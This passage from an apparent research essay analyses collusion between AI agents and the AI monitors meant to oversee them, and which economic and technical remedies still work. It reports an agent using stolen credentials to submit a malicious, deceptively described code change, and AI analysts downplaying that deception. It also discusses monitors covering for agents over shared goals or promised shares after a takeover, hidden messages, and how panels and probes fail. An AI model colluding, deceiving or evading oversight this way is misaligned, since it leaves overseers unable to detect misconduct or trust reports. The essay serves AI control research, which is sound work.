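The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the agent had the message board's approval.

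The attack was over by then, so the agent could no longer offer the analysts anything, and their leniency couldn't help it succeed. The investigators saw no specific evidence that either analyst had deliberately played down the deception, but couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them in some of its analysis. The case looks more like the shared outlook that Kwak describes in human regulators, because the second analyst treated the board's approval as a justification.

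The same weakness affects the evidence on motives. Analysts of this kind labelled the 100 agents, and the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. The investigators worry that the analysts described the agents' reasoning too charitably, which would make the accounts of altruism less reliable than the blunter remarks about beating the scorer. In a post that The Code archived, Greenblatt still says the investigators gained a pretty good overall understanding of how the agents reasoned about helping other AIs.

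## Which remedies against bribery still work when nobody is bribed

The GPT-5.6 Sol analysts that softened their accounts of the Hugging Face attack received nothing in return, so searching for a payment would not have exposed them. Most economic remedies for collusion work by disrupting an exchange. Some still help when a monitor stays silent for another reason, but which ones help depends on that reason.

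### Paying more for reports

A collusion-proof contract makes reporting worth more to the monitor than any bribe the agent can offer. The same approach works when the monitor would stay silent without a bribe, provided it wants the reward. In the earlier example, a monitor that fully shares the agent's goals gains 10 points by staying silent, so it reports once the amount it loses by staying silent, *c*, exceeds 10. Two models that trade favours worth 10 points, with a *D* of 0.9, start reporting each other when *c* passes about 8.2. Two copies that review each other, reason evidentially and make the same choice 90 percent of the time do so when *c* passes 8.

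A monitor won't respond to points if it cares only about keeping a river undammed, or if it hopes for a share of the world after a takeover. In the second case, humans can outbid the agent by leaving more of the world's resources to the monitor's goals. If the agent promises 10 percent and has a one-in-five chance of success, humans can outbid it with anything above 2 percent.

Some penalties also work on monitors that don't care about points. Idowu and colleagues suggest taking away a model's tools, shared memory or communication channels, or barring it from further work. These penalties can deter a monitor that needs such access to pursue its goal. But if other copies can pursue the same goal, the principal has to restrict the whole model, which is a much greater loss than restricting one instance.

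### Making a bribe impossible to price

Another remedy prevents the two parties from agreeing on a bribe. It relies on a problem the economist George Akerlof described in the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad, or "lemons", and buyers don't. A buyer who offers an average price mostly attracts the owners of lemons, so trade can collapse even when both sides could gain from it.

*Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018) shows how a principal can create this problem on purpose. For example, suppose a company wants to open a branch at whichever of two sites suits it better. Only the manager and a supervisor know which site that is, and the manager would gain 10 from the wrong choice. An ordinary contract can't keep both of them honest, because the company would have to pay the pair over 10 more for naming site 1 than site 2 to prevent a lie when site 1 is right, and over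 10 more for naming site 2 than site 1 to prevent a lie when site 2 is right.

The company instead picks one of three contracts at random and tells only the supervisor which one. The payments and fines in the contracts average out to zero for both the supervisor and the manager if they tell the truth. Suppose site 1 is right and the manager wants them both to name site 2.

| Contract | What the lie is worth to the manager, before any bribe | Smallest bribe the supervisor will accept |
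|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 32 | 11 |
| C | −12 | −11 |

Under contract C, the supervisor earns 11 by lying and would pay the manager to join in. If the manager offers 5, the supervisor accepts under A and C, and the manager gains 5 under A but loses 17 under C. An offer of 12 would succeed under all three contracts, but the lie is worth only 10 to the manager on average. No bribe is worth offering, because the supervisor is cheapest to bribe when the lie harms the manager most.

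Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that such contracts let a principal achieve, at no net cost, anything it could achieve if the supervisor's information were public. Better information then always makes the supervisor more useful, whereas Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that too much information could make a supervisor less useful.

The proof treats collusion as a bargain between two parties. In a revised version, von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020) state that the supervisor cares only about the wage and has no other reason to misreport. A monitor that shares the agent's goal doesn't need to agree on a price, so uncertainty about the price doesn't stop it from colluding. The remedy also doesn't work if the monitor is promised a share of the world after a takeover, because the principal can't set payments at that point.

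Secret rewards can still deter an agent that relies on a sympathetic monitor. In the earlier example, the agent cheats only if it is more than 75 percent sure the monitor will stay silent, and the monitor gains 10 points by staying silent. Suppose the principal sets the reward for reporting, *c*, at 5 in two-thirds of runs and at 15 in the rest, and tells only the monitor. The monitor then stays silent in 67 percent of runs, which is below the agent's 75 percent threshold. The average *c* is only 8.3, whereas a fixed *c* would have to exceed 10. But this works only if the monitor wants the reward as well as the shared outcome.

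Secretly varying the monitor's reward for reporting could also disrupt exchanges of favours, since a monitor that reports when its reward is high will seem to its partner to have betrayed it. Copies that review each other would also have different rewards, so each copy's choice would be weaker evidence of the other's.

### Rotating partners and erasing records

As an equivalent of rotating human auditors, Idowu and colleagues suggest changing which models work together, giving them pseudonyms that change over time, and delaying or pooling feedback so that an agent can't tell who did what.

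Rotation makes it harder to return favours, but the principal may need many possible partners for it to work. Suppose two models meet in one period out of 50, with *b* = 10, *c* = 2 and a *D* of 0.99, and always find out who reported them. A monitor that reports saves 2 points now but risks future favours worth 0.02 × 99 × 4, or about 8 points, so it stays silent. The principal would need about 200 possible partners to make reporting worthwhile, or about 20 if *D* were 0.9.

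The partners also have to be different models, because replacing one instance with another changes nothing if they share an impersonal goal.

Erasing the records is more effective, because a model can't return a favour it has no record of. But the principal should erase both the monitor's and the agent's records, because agents in Cahyono's experiment mostly kept accepting unverified work after he replaced their partners.

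Neither measure affects copies that cooperate because they reason alike, since they don't need a shared history. Rotation works against collusion based on shared goals only if the new monitor has different goals. When the agent promises the monitor a share, rotation can force it to promise more in total, because it has to win over every monitor that might read its work.

### Leniency for whoever reports first

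Competition authorities break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues give the example of European truck makers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a similar scheme for embodied AI agents, such as robots. Each agent pays a deposit. An agent that reports a conspiracy receives the deposits of those it names if the report proves true, and loses a deposit of its own otherwise. The whistleblower appears to face the same penalties as the others, which makes it harder for them to identify. The scheme works only on agents that value the deposits.

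An honest monitor can report immediately and doesn't need immunity. Leniency matters to a monitor that is considering silence, because the agent might confess first. In the original example, *c* is 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5. If the agent also has a 40 percent chance of confessing, the risk of exposure rises from 10 to 46 percent and *c* rises to 15.8.

The threat that the agent will confess is credible if the agent mainly wants a high score. An agent that wants the river undammed won't confess, because confessing would ruin the plan, so the threat doesn't deter a monitor that knows this.

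Leniency for confessing may also fail when the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model. Idowu and colleagues describe leniency as creating a prisoner's dilemma among the colluders, but evidential reasoners who expect to choose alike cooperate by staying silent. The principal can avoid this by questioning the copies in turn and telling the second whether the first has confessed.

Leniency has a different use when the agent has promised the monitor a share of what it gains from a takeover. A monitor that has let one suspicious step pass may keep covering for the agent because, if exposed, it would lose whatever humans would have left it. Suppose humans would leave it 1 percent, the agent has promised it 10 percent, and the chance of a successful takeover falls from 20 to 5 percent. The expected value of staying silent then falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, so the monitor will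 confess if it can still keep its 1 percent.

Idowu and colleagues warn that rewards for confessing could lead agents to file false reports against competitors, or to take turns colluding and confessing. A model may also have learned to collude without representing what it does as collusion, in which case it can't confess.

### Following the money

Human investigators who search for hidden payments will find none when collusion rests on shared goals or correlated decisions. A promised share would be paid only after the takeover, when an investigation would be too late. Returned favours leave a trace only in the models' verdicts. Reading the models' messages may not help either, since the sales agents that kept prices high never discussed doing so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says such collusion is also hard to establish afterwards, and recommends looking for patterns across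 all the participants, such as prices that move together.

Reciprocity between monitors would also show up as a pattern, since two models might pass each other's work too easily while remaining strict with everyone else's. A shared goal would make a monitor lenient on particular subjects. Suppose a principal plants 100 faults in reports about river dams and 100 in other reports, and a monitor misses 30 of the first group and 5 of the second. The monitor might be protecting the river, or it might know little about dams. If half of the faults in the dam reports favour building the dam and half favour leaving the river alone, a monitor that knows little about dams should miss both kinds about equally, while one that is protecting the river should miss mainly the second kind.

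Idowu and colleagues warn that shared training data can make models behave alike without any coordination. This test compares a monitor with itself, so it doesn't rely on similarities between models.

### Looking inside the monitor

Developers can also train a probe, a small classifier, to recognise a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). Several studies reported that probes could detect secret collusion almost perfectly, but the studies compared agents told to collude with agents given no such instruction.

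*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) tested whether collusion probes detect the decision to collude or only the instruction to do so. Groups of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. Some copies had secret instructions to push the worse option. Others had the same instructions plus a note that they had decided to refuse. Given one colluder and one refuser, a probe built by a published method gave the colluder the higher score only 46 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

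A probe trained to separate the two groups got essentially every pair right, but only 61 percent after Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions from the text. Timing had also inflated earlier results. A rule that just looked for votes for the colluders' option identified successful collusion almost perfectly after the vote but detected nothing before it.

When a monitor stays silent for its own reasons, a probe has no secret instruction to detect, so two other tests are more relevant. In the first, the agents all had the same instructions and chose freely whether to collude. A probe trained on their choices later distinguished colluders from refusers 73 percent of the time without the instructions in view, so the activations contain some information about the decision. In the second, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the weights and gave no instruction to collude. Probes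 then separated the colluders from honest agents 99.5 percent of the time. This result is encouraging for detecting shared goals, although the probes may have picked up some other effect of the training.

The probe trained on free choices caught 45 percent of collusion attempts in the main test and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the other discussions. If one code review in 1,000 involved collusion and the same rates applied, 100,000 reviews would produce about 45 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. A principal could use such a probe to choose which reviews to repeat, but an alarm alone would be weak grounds for punishing a monitor.

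### Using several monitors

If one monitor might stay silent, the principal can add more and investigate whenever any of them reports. Suppose each of five monitors has a 50 percent chance of staying silent about a piece of misconduct. If they decide independently, all five stay silent about 3 percent of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup>). The figure is 50 percent if their decisions are perfectly correlated, the same as with one monitor.

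Real models' errors are partly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula divides the number of judges by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other judges, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to produce less than one such case. If each monitor stays silent half the time, five monitors worth only two independent ones would all stay silent about 25 percent of the time.

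Adding more models to a panel barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models was worth only about two independent votes when measured by right and wrong answers. But they could improve small panels by replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes. So a principal choosing five monitors shouldn't simply take the five highest scorers.

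Both studies measured honest mistakes. Deliberate silence might be less correlated across monitors, since models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily have the same goals. It might be more correlated if the monitors are copies with the same goal. Every additional monitor also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2 percent of honest work, five independent monitors together flag almost 10 percent.

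### Whether capable systems would cooperate anyway

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that developers can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems. Collusion is easier, he says, when there are few parties with similar histories and aims, when they communicate freely and act repeatedly in view of each other, and when they all know that these conditions hold. It is also easier if the plan can survive a few defections. Developers can reverse each condition by using many different systems with conflicting jobs, limiting what passes between them, and having each make a single decision with no memory of earlier ones.

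Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to do most of this, since they already want several competing proposals for a difficult task and several critics with different expertise. Any one critic could expose a deception, so hiding misconduct from a panel of monitors requires all of them to stay silent. But larger groups can help colluders when one helpful member is enough, as in the wiki experiment by Tan and colleagues, where larger groups of copies found more missing answers.

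Yudkowsky thinks this underestimates the systems. If twenty of them are far more intelligent than their designers and would all do better by cooperating, he expects them to find a way, whatever arrangement the designers choose to prevent it. They can cooperate despite having different goals, because they can divide the gains. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from each other, and he doubts that developers can build such a pair with current methods. He accepts that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asks what those systems could do to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler answers that they could design and test defences in advance, and that rejecting his approach would take something closer to a proof than a general appeal to intelligence.

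*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* supports Yudkowsky's side with an analogy in which a tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they understand each other better and talk more often, so they can always offer each other a better deal than the tribe can. Drexler's limits on communication are meant to prevent such talks. The post replies that superintelligent systems could hide messages in ordinary text, or could do without messages because better reasoners increasingly think alike, even when their goals differ.

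Even if that is right, predicting another system doesn't give a monitor a reason to help it. Yudkowsky assumes that each system gains from cooperation. A monitor whose only goal is a high score in the current episode gains nothing from a later division of the world, and one with longer-term goals still has to believe that the winner will give it a share. His argument is strongest for systems that have such goals and are capable enough to make their promises credible to each other.

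On an intermediate view, a large and carefully arranged group of different systems could make collusion very unlikely, but two superintelligent systems that interact without such constraints would almost certainly collude. A single agent with a single monitor is closer to the second case, so Drexler's argument gives little reassurance to a developer who relies on that arrangement.

Experiments with AI sellers test some of Drexler's conditions, though with models far below superintelligence. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly without communicating. Prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. When one of two sellers saw less market data than the other, the increase fell from 22 to 7 percent. Pairing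 a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

Diversity helped less in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which put cheap models from four companies into markets with four sellers. Markets that mixed two models were no less collusive on average than markets with one, and the mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive. Only markets with one seller from each company were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. A model's own tendencies mattered more than whether it differed from the others. A principal should therefore test how candidate monitors behave together rather than assume that different suppliers make them independent.

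Monitors that each give one verdict without seeing the others' should find it harder than these sellers to trade favours, but those restrictions don't change the monitors' preferences.

The table shows where each remedy can help.

| Remedy | Shared goals | Promised share of the world | Returned favours | Copies that reason alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward for reports | Only if the monitor also wants the reward | Only if humans offer a share too | Yes, if the monitor wants the reward | Yes, if the monitor wants the reward |
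| Secret contracts | Can deter the agent if the monitor also wants the reward | No | Can make honest reports look like betrayal | Can make choices less alike |
| Rotating partners and erasing records | Only if the new monitor has different goals | Can raise the agent's costs | Yes, especially erasing records | No |
| Leniency for the first to report | No | Helps a monitor that changes its mind | Yes, if the parties value immunity | Only if the principal asks them in turn |
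| Following the money | Only through patterns in verdicts | No | Only through patterns in verdicts | No |
| Probes | Promising in one test | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Several different monitors | Yes, if their goals differ | Yes, if each wants its own share | Yes, if at least one doesn't trade favours | Yes, if they reason differently |
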